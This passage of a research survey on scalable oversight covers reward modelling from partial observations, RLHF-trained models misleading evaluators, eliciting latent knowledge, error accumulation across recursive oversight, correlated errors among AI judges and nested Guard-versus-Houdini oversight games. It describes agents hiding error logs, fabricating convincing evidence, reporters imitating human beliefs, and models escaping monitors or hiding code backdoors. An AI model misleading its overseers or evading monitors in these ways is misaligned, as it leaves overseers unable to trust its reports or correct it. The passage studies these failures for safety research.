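The definition is about trust and doesn't require the overseer to be right. Christiano accepts this because he aims to remove a particular reason for expecting harm. Universality also depends on whose trust counts, so a debate that Alice judges can't be universal from Paul's point of view unless he believes that she knows everything he knows. The low-bandwidth overseers described earlier can't use some of what we know, so we couldn't trust them over ourselves on every question.

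Whether a tree of people can match a learned model depends on how the model works. If it deduces its answers from learned axioms, people can check that the axioms would have predicted the training data and then follow the deductions. If it simulates a room atom by atom, they also have to work out which atoms make up Alice. Christiano thought that none of the practical overseers he listed, including HCH with tools for inspecting C's internal workings, would plausibly be universal without additional mechanisms.

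### Training on what evaluators can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what reward modelling learns from evaluators who see only part of what happened. In their model, evaluators form beliefs about the rest and compare outcomes by the value they expect, with the usual Bradley-Terry noise. If the same events always produce the same observations, a standard reward model with unlimited comparisons learns how good events *look*. Let J(π) be the average true value of policy π and J_obs(π) its average apparent value. Then

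J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π),

where E⁺ is the average amount by which evaluators overestimate what happened, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with a policy that is truly optimal:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the trained policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent value.
- *Overjustification*: the trained policy has a lower E⁻ but also a lower true value, because the agent pays a cost to make its good work visible.

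They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, the trained policy must show at least one of these failures. This follows from the equation. Compared with the truly optimal policy, the trained policy has higher apparent value but lower true value, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

In their examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a successful installation is worth 10 points, a failed one −6, and skipping the job 0. Installation succeeds half the time, so an honest attempt is worth 2 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. The agent can also use a command that hides error messages, which makes a failure slightly worse, at −7. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent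 hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the job, so it values the outcome at −1.4. Hiding errors then looks worth 4.3 on average, although it is really worth 1.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors over an honest attempt, a problem called deceptive inflation, unless the evaluator is at least 86% sure that an empty log conceals a failure.

Now suppose installation succeeds nine times in ten, and the software prints nothing when it does. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the user loses 3 points by reading the log after a success. If the evaluator thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or a skipped job, the options compare as follows.

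| Option | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| Install with a detailed log | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Skip the job | 0 | 5.0 |

The agent chooses the detailed log, which is overjustification. More trust doesn't help, because if the evaluator is 80% sure that an empty log means success, skipping the job looks worth 8 and the agent stops doing it. Quiet installation never looks best, because an empty log earns the same approval whether or not the agent did anything, and trying to install risks a visible error. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of a similar case, agents also switched from detailed logs to skipping as trust rose.

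Lang and colleagues note that the gap between true and apparent value disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its environment. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback without watching anything. Understanding the agent can therefore make up for not seeing what it did, which is why Christiano wanted overseers to know what the agent knows.

### Did reward modelling teach models to mislead people?

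*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) looked for this effect in human evaluators. The language models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

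For reading, training used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests, which imitated how evaluators checked code. Answers barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
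|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They were still careful, using the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spending slightly longer than before on programs. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

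Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original code. The reading model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, this left out the information needed for the answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so training could only teach the model to sound right. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

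They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model (Llama 3.1) that reasoned before answering, and gave the full passage to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall. They didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether arguments from those models became more persuasive.

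The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique. They said that cutting inputs is common where computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to check it. Withholding it from the reward model is a reasonable way to study weak evaluators, but this doesn't explain why the agent should lack the passage too. Without the passage, the agent couldn't know the answer, so it didn't know more than its evaluator. The reading result is therefore evidence that reward modelling can train persuasion when it can't train accuracy, but we can learn little from it about hidden knowledge.

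The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Allowing for what evaluators believe

If developers knew how evaluators fill in what they can't see, they could correct for it. Standard reward modelling treats a verdict on an empty log as a verdict on what really happened. Lang and colleagues propose treating it as a verdict on the mixture of events the evaluator had in mind, and searching for values that would explain the verdicts.

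With unlimited feedback and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, this determines the true values up to a constant and the *ambiguity*, which consists of all changes to the values that average out to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees. The paper's version of the silent installation has no ambiguity, so the feedback determines which policy is best. Some ambiguity remains when the agent can hide errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command. Feedback therefore reveals only an average over the two cases. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, it makes the same choices when both are worth 10 as when success with normal logging is worth 0 and success with hidden errors is worth 20. A learner that wrongly settles on the second pair of values will still train the agent to hide errors.

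Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four small simulated cases. Standard reward modelling never found the best policy, and the corrected version found it in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback was ambiguous. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. The larger difficulty is finding out what those beliefs are. They differ between people, and nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them.

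### Asking the agent what it knows

The evaluator could also get the missing information by questioning the agent. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's plans, compares the overseer to a boss who questions an employee closely about every detail of a report. The overseer thoroughly checks a random sample of the agent's justifications and penalises any that seem subversive. This makes the agent safe only to the extent that its justifications reflect its real reasons.

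Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to give such answers honestly. They imagine a building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to highly rated ones. Some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering to forecast the video correctly.

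So the developers add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple scenarios in which people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- A *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds.
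- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people are right, so scenarios that people label correctly can't distinguish them. If people mislabel 1% of the scenarios, the direct translator disagrees with 1% of the labels and the human simulator with none, so training favours the human simulator. The human simulator then fails on questions about tampering that people can't detect, which are the questions the reporter was meant to answer. Lang and colleagues' standard reward model makes the same error, since it learns how events look instead of what they are worth.

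The developers could also favour reporters with some property that honest ones should have. A direct translator may be simpler, because it doesn't need to contain a model of human reasoning. But if the predictor is large and complicated enough, translating it may be harder than imitating a person. Another idea is to favour varied answers, because honest ones should depend on many facts that people can't see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a dishonest reporter could also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that a person would find believable.

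### Why better assistants may not be enough

Amplification and recursive reward modelling can leave this problem unsolved even if they make people better informed. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that both schemes work, so that people have assistants who do research and describe the results honestly. These people can correctly label many scenarios that would fool anyone working alone, and their labels rule out a reporter that imitates unassisted people. A reporter that imitates *assisted* people still fits all the labels, and it goes wrong only if the vault's AI knows something that the assisted people don't.

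Christiano and colleagues argue that an agent could know something its assisted evaluator does not because "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error. It keeps whatever improves the predictions, whether or not anyone can explain it. People and their assistants have to discover the same facts in a form that people can follow, which may take more computing power. For example, training a system to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one to explain why a given protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computing power than ordinary training. If finding explanations takes ten times as much, assistants trained within that limit will know less than the agent they help to judge.

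This is a worst-case argument, and in their method one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. The argument doesn't show that explanations usually take so much work. Assistants could also save work by sharing the agent's internal computation, as Christiano suggests for practical overseers. But someone would then have to ensure that the assistants translate that computation honestly, which is the problem the assistants were supposed to solve.

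Christiano and colleagues describe two replies from people who are more optimistic. One is that the problem will be easy in practice. A model trained to answer simple questions honestly may also answer hard ones honestly, or researchers may learn to read its knowledge directly. Wen and colleagues tried reading a model's knowledge with a *probe*, which looks for signs of bad behaviour in the model's internal activations. The probe was nearly perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs that had misled evaluators. This is weak evidence against the optimists, because the model that wrote the misleading programs may not have represented them as faulty.

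The other reply is that developers may never need a worst-case solution. They could use recursive reward modelling or debate for systems weak enough that people can still follow each piece of the work, and have those systems find a better method for their successors. The recursion would then only need to work for a limited number of levels. Christiano and colleagues objected to relying on this because a method that works for systems at human level might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. They also thought the worst case might be solvable, and Christiano put the chance of that at perhaps 50%.

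### Imitative generalisation

If gradient descent finds facts that research misses, developers could use a similar search to find facts *for people*. In *imitative generalisation*, the search covers possible changes to how people understand the world, which one can picture as notes to read before making a prediction. In the transit example, one note might be "cheap joints crack after eight winters on clay". The method has three steps:

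1. Train a model to predict what people, with their assistants, would forecast after reading any given note.
2. Search for the note that leads to the most accurate forecasts on existing data, such as the maintenance records.
3. Give people that note and have them judge new designs with it.

The note about clay would make forecasts of past failures more accurate, so the search should favour it. Evaluators who have read it would give the cheap design 3 points instead of 8. People only have to be able to use the pattern once the search has found it, rather than discover it through research. *Towards formalizing universality* contains a related idea for an overseer, in which one tree of people rates possible advice and another answers the question using the best-rated advice.

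Christiano and colleagues regard imitative generalisation as even more speculative than amplification or recursive reward modelling. Its main weakness, which remains even if every step works, is that the most useful note may be one that nobody can interpret. It might be an enormous simulation with instructions for running it, rather than a sentence about joints and clay. In the SmartVault, people could use such a note to forecast every video correctly and still not know whether the diamond is there, because nothing in the note would correspond to "diamond" or "robber". This difference between the concepts in the model and the concepts people care about is called an *ontology mismatch*.

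They might be able to study the simulation until they recognised the diamond in it, which could take far less time than discovering the simulation themselves. Developers could then train a reporter to make the same translation, but they would need a way to tell a correct translation from one that just agrees with what people would believe anyway. Christiano and colleagues' rough plan for a reward signal that is safe to maximise combines imitative generalisation, amplification and an honest reporter. They expected much of the difficulty to lie in the reporter.

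## Do errors grow or shrink as the recursion deepens?

Recursive reward modelling may run to many levels, so its safety depends on how a mistake at one level affects the next. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compares the hierarchy of agents to a proof by induction, which establishes a statement for every natural number by proving it for 1 and then proving that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Likewise, if the first agent, A1, is aligned, and if an aligned A(k−1) always leads to an aligned A(k), then every agent is aligned.

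Leike and colleagues' case for recursive reward modelling depends on reward modelling yielding aligned agents and on errors not accumulating without limit. They call the second condition an important open question. They hope that training can correct itself, for example by using several agents instead of one or training agents to look for mistakes.

### What the inductive step would have to show

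The inductive step requires that a single round of reward modelling always produces an aligned agent when the evaluator has an aligned assistant. Nobody can prove this without knowing what a single round converges to, and the rail joint example contradicts it, because a perfectly aligned assistant may not know about the cracks.

An induction over levels therefore needs a stronger property than "aligned". A better candidate is "aligned, and knows enough to help judge the next agent". Mathematicians often make an induction work by strengthening the statement in this way, but they must then prove the stronger statement at every step.

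The induction also assumes that A(k−1) is finished before it helps to train A(k). Leike and colleagues think that in practice it may make more sense to train all the agents together, so that each one learns from the kind of work it will actually be given. A(k−1) would then still be changing while it helps to train A(k), so the assumption would not hold.

### How much of an error passes on

Real agents will be at best approximately aligned, so the induction has to work with small errors. Let e(k) be the error of agent A(k), say the share of cases in which it does something its user would reject on full information. In the simplest model, each level adds an error b of its own and passes on a times the error of the level before:

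e(k) = b + a × e(k−1), starting from e(0) = 0.

With a made-up b of 0.02, the errors are as follows.

| Value of a | After 1 level | After 5 levels | After 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.26 | above 1 |

An error share can't exceed 1, so in the last row the model is no longer valid by the tenth level. If a is less than 1, the error never exceeds b/(1−a), which is 0.04 in the first row. The induction then works in an approximate form, because if A(k−1) has an error of at most b/(1−a), so does A(k). If a is 1 or more, no such limit exists.

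The same threshold appears when an agent plans by feeding a learned model's predictions back into the model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the error after H steps grows roughly like εL^H/(L−1), where ε is the error of one step and L measures how much a step magnifies a small difference.

The term b covers everything that goes wrong within a level, including alignment collapse during retraining and what Leike and colleagues call the *reward-result gap*, where the agent fails to learn what a correct reward model rewards. This means b can be large even when the evaluation is right. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes experiments by Lin in which models learned to write code from a reward that reliably checked whether the code worked, yet their success rate rose and then collapsed in the same run, sometimes to near zero.

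Several things influence a, some raising it and others lowering it. One is how many assistants a person relies on. In imitative amplification, if a person consults ten copies of a model that each give a ruinous answer 1% of the time, at least one answer is ruinous about 9.6% of the time. If one ruinous answer is enough to spoil the result, a is nearly 10.

Paul Christiano has pointed out that reinforcement learning is more tolerant of random failures. If the overseer malfunctions 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent still has good reason to avoid terrible actions. But reinforcement learning is much less tolerant of systematic errors, as in the earlier example of the odd outputs.

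An assistant can also hold its successor back. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had one language model mark the multiple-choice answers of others, using its own answers as the key. It overrated less accurate models, because they often shared its mistakes, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked them wrong whenever they were right and it wasn't. In recursive reward modelling, A(k) is meant to surpass A(k−1). If the person simply trusted A(k−1), training would penalise A(k) for being right where A(k−1) was wrong, and A(k) would inherit all of A(k−1)'s errors.

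The person can reduce a by checking what the assistant reports. However, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation as levels are added, so a may well rise with depth. An experiment could estimate a by planting known errors in one level's assistants and measuring how many appear in the next agent, perhaps in the setups where models train their successors.

### Correcting errors by voting

Christiano's remedy for growing errors is *reliability amplification*, a step that makes an agent more reliable but somewhat less able. Developers would alternate it with ordinary amplification, which has the opposite effect. The basic idea is redundancy, as in computers that calculate a result three times and take the majority answer.

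Suppose five evaluators vote, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and four of the evaluators are useless.

Independent votes would change how errors build up over the levels. If each level relies on the majority of three independent assistants, the recurrence becomes

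e(k) = b + 3e(k−1)² − 2e(k−1)³.

With b = 0.02, the error settles at about 0.021 however deep the recursion goes. It settles only if b is below about 0.096. Above that, voting removes less error than each level adds, and the error keeps climbing. *Geometry, Reliability, and Spacetime Dynamics of Hyper-Simplex Fractal Networks* (2026) gives a similar theorem for large trees of majority votes. If each node's own failure rate q is below a threshold, the failure rate at the top of the tree stays below 2q at every depth. The theorem assumes that nodes fail independently.

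Evaluators can't always take a simple majority, because a question may have many good answers. Christiano therefore has three agents talk, propose an action each, and vote for every proposal they approve of. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. If each agent is bad with a small probability ε, two of them are bad only about 3ε² of the time. When just one is bad, the outcome depends on whether the two good agents recognise each other's proposals as good. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents that give different good answers can't agree with each other, voting can't distinguish the bad answer from the good ones, so it can't bring the error below 1%.

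Long tasks make voting harder still. Three good agents may propose first steps that belong to three different plans. Once the group picks one, only the agent that proposed it knows how to continue, so the others can no longer correct that agent. Christiano suggests that the agents would need to develop a shared plan. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the other two could also sway the discussion. Voting also makes errors more common on questions that most evaluators get wrong. For example, if each of five evaluators is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

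When these problems are absent, voting can work extremely well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves in the right order. For each move, the system asked the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and its wrong answers are independent and always the same, the vote is right with probability

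1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)³).

A model that is wrong once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes over the million-move puzzle. With voting, the formula gives one mistake in a billion moves, or about a 0.1% chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. The vote lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The conditions were favourable because the prompt gave the model the correct strategy, each step had one right answer, and the researchers had fixed the division into steps in advance. Judging a chapter of a novel meets none of these conditions. The researchers also discarded overlong or badly formatted answers, mainly because such answers tended to be wrong on the same steps. Even with these advantages, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

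Correlation between mistakes on different steps matters less than correlation between evaluators' mistakes on the same step. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a chain of L steps succeeds with probability at least 1−δ if the error rate at each step is at most δ/L, regardless of how the errors depend on earlier steps. To keep the overall failure rate of a thousand-step chain to 5%, it is enough for each step to fail at most once in 20,000 attempts. Voting can achieve such a rate only if evaluators of the same step rarely share a mistake.

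### AI evaluators share many of their mistakes

Language models share mistakes, and better models share more of them. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

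Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and the best single judge reached 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. The test sentences included many on which people disagree, and a judge counted as wrong whenever it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

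Preference judgements, the kind that reward models learn from, show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models. The correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right 91–93% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges with 92% accuracy each would reach about 98%. A few wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of these shared errors, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

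A simple model shows what such correlations do to the five evaluators. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) describes checkers with a *common shock*. With probability ρ, a case hits a blind spot that they share, and either all of them miss the problem or none does. Otherwise they err independently. In this model, the correlation between any two checkers' errors is ρ. If each evaluator is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong at these rates:

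| Error correlation | Five evaluators | Unlimited evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0% |
| 0.21 | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.39 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.56, five evaluators remove only 40% of the errors, and adding more makes almost no difference. Evaluators of a different kind may help more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, although the three best judges alone were still slightly more accurate. People may add independent evidence in the same way, but the recursion exists because people can't judge the work unaided. If A1, A2 and the rest are one model at successive times, the evaluators are about as similar as they could be.

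### Ten papers that share an assumption

Voting needs several evaluators to answer the same question. Recursive schemes also combine answers to *different* questions, and shared mistakes cause problems there too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols can't combine sub-judgements that are both uncertain and correlated. Debate, for instance, reduces a claim to a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right. But many sub-judgements are probabilities, and combining them correctly requires knowing how they depend on one another.

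In their example, an AI agent has written ten research papers, and each gives evidence that its successor isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the papers are treated as independent evidence, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence from all of them fails.

Made-up numbers show how much an error in a shared theory can matter. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of scheming, and each of ten papers reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, passing all ten reduces the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all the tests is wrong, in which case any agent passes all ten, the probability is about 9%. Checking the papers one at a time won't reveal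 the error, because each paper can be right about its own test.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and research methods that rest on common assumptions. Three papers may also depend on one another as a group even when no two are correlated, and measurements on pairs, like Kohli's, would not detect this. These dependencies can also change suddenly, for example if a new agent learns to do something that many of the papers had ruled out.

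One proposal is for an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which a second agent would score by how well it can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to check and fewer correlations to untangle. But studies that reproduce the original conclusions perfectly will also reproduce any mistake the original research shares, so the method helps only if the mistake is easier to notice in the shorter version. Picking out a few key papers is simpler, but the result then depends on whoever picks them.

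Other proposals are to test whether agents can predict sets of correlated events, and to try new oversight protocols with non-experts on problems that experts can check. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another looks for them with AI help. That would show which mistakes reviewers miss, but only among those someone thought to plant. Engineers who assess the safety of other systems already draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which may help with known dependencies.

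### A theorem about confidence

Repeated training might correct errors by itself, even if evaluators can't reliably correct one another. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer a proof. It proves that when language models act as their own reward models, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. This looks like a recursion with *a* below 1.

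The reward in their analysis, however, is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to an answer. An answer earns more reward if the model already considers it likely, and no person judges anything. If p is the probability that the final model gives to its own favourite answer, the theorem limits how often p is low. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of questions with p ≤ 1−δ is at most

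(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1+√(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here T is the number of rounds and n is the number of comparisons in each. The starting model's uncertainty, κ₀, is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of its most likely answer. The lowest probability of any most likely answer in any round is c, and γ measures the smallest lead of a most likely answer over the runner-up. The bound has no term for human preferences, or even for the correct answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they present the result as a guarantee for alignment.

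A model's doubt can shrink as quickly as the theorem guarantees while its answer stays wrong. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to Sydney as the capital of Australia and 40% to Canberra. With a penalty strength of 1, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%. The model's confidence in Sydney rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

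Even as a statement about confidence, the result is weaker than it looks, because all the later rounds together can at most halve the bound. Since c is the lowest probability of any favourite answer, including those of the starting model, κ₀ can't be greater than 1/c. The part of the bound that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the constant part.

The original self-rewarding systems have the model judge its answers explicitly, which may catch some mistakes that probabilities alone would miss. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that such systems can still reinforce errors while the scores they give themselves rise. A model that sets tasks and another that solves them can also increasingly agree on wrong answers.

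### The odds of a chain of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely a whole chain of oversight is to succeed. They treat each level as a game between an overseer, the *Guard*, and a usually stronger system, the *Houdini*, which tries to get past it. They had language models play both roles in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly their enemy.
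- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for harmful behaviour that the Houdini has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the result.

They used the results to give each model an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player who is 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, measured by the models' Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

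In *nested* oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The Guard has to win every round, so Engels and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of winning each round. For each game, they chose the number of rounds that gives the best result. The estimates below assume a gap of 400 points between the first Guard and the final Houdini.

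| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both roles improve, the Guard faster |
| Debate | 51.7% | The Guard improves, the Houdini doesn't |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both roles improve, the Houdini faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | The Guard improves, the Houdini hardly changes |

Debate does best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so its 51.7% is barely better than chance. The estimates also extend the fitted lines far beyond the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis tested won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The 10% figure therefore probably describes stronger players than any observed, and it depends on the lines not levelling off.

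The model is more useful for showing when extra levels help. Suppose skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability. Suppose also that a Guard has an 800-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, so it wins 99% of their games. With a single round, the Guard then wins 50% of the time. With two rounds, each with a gap of 400 points, the Guards win both 83% of the time. They win every round 88% of the time with five rounds and 85% with ten. Smaller gaps make each round easier to win, but more rounds give the Guards more chances to lose.

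If neither role has an advantage at equal ability, extra rounds make oversight less likely to succeed. With a total gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one round and 6% with two, because the Guard is the weaker player in each round. Nested oversight therefore requires games in which overseeing is much easier than evading oversight, much as recursive reward modelling requires evaluation to be easier than the task.

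The recurrence allows a model to pass on a small bias that makes its successor slightly worse, but the games do not. In each round, the Guard either loses, which ends the chain, or wins, which makes the next model fully trustworthy. Engels and colleagues note that real rounds may depend on one another in ways that compound or reduce errors. Their Houdinis were also models instructed to misbehave, and playing at escape in a story is a different skill from deceiving an actual overseer.

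## What has been proved about these schemes, and under which assumptions?

The evidence on how errors build up comes from simplified models and from experiments with particular AI systems. Researchers have also proved theorems about recursive reward modelling and related schemes, mostly using computational complexity theory. This field studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The researchers model the human evaluator as a computer program of limited power and work out the hardest questions the whole scheme can still answer correctly.

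### The evaluator as a fast program

A program runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of its input, such as n² steps for n symbols. For 100 symbols, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them.

| Class | Which problems it contains | Example |
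|---|---|---|
| P | A program can find the answer in polynomial time. | Can a passenger get from one station to another with at most five changes? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. | Is there a round trip that visits every station exactly once? |
| PSPACE | A program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. | Can the first player force a win from a given position in the board game Hex? |
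| EXP | A program can find the answer in exponential time. | Can White force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP, but not that any two neighbouring classes differ.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compares plain reward modelling to solving a problem in NP. The agent proposes a behaviour x, and the user checks whether it meets some condition φ. In logical notation, the task is ∃x φ(x), meaning that some x satisfies φ. For example, no known polynomial-time algorithm finds a round trip that visits every station in a rail network exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed trip by ticking off the stations.

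A second level of recursion corresponds to ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where ∀ means "for all". Agent A2 proposes a transit plan x, A1 replies with an objection y, and the user decides whether the plan survives it. A plan is good if it survives every objection. With k levels, "there exists" and "for all" alternate k times. At any fixed depth such problems are in PSPACE, and they make up all of PSPACE if the depth can grow with the length of the question. But the user sees only one objection, and surviving it shows that the plan is good only if A1 would have found a fatal objection if one existed.

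Leike and colleagues use the analogy to support the assumption that evaluating is often easier than producing, since most researchers believe that P and NP differ. They also use it to suggest that the scheme might cover a very general range of tasks, since mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations. That suggestion seems too generous, because a counterexample to a claim about all whole numbers may be too long for any user to read.

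The assumed gap between finding a solution and checking one is also smaller than it was in 2018. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, takes exponential time. Whether P equals NP remains open.

### What the schemes can reach at the optimum

This kind of analysis began with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. If both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is a natural comparison because a debate is a game, and deciding which player can force a win is a typical PSPACE problem.

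In 2020 Hubinger extended the analysis to amplification and recursive reward modelling. A scheme *accesses* a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time human has a strategy that makes every model with the lowest possible loss answer every instance correctly. The human can consult the model during training, and the model can be as powerful as needed. This definition is close to Hubinger's "outer aligned at optimum", but it covers only questions with a definite answer and allows a different strategy for each problem.

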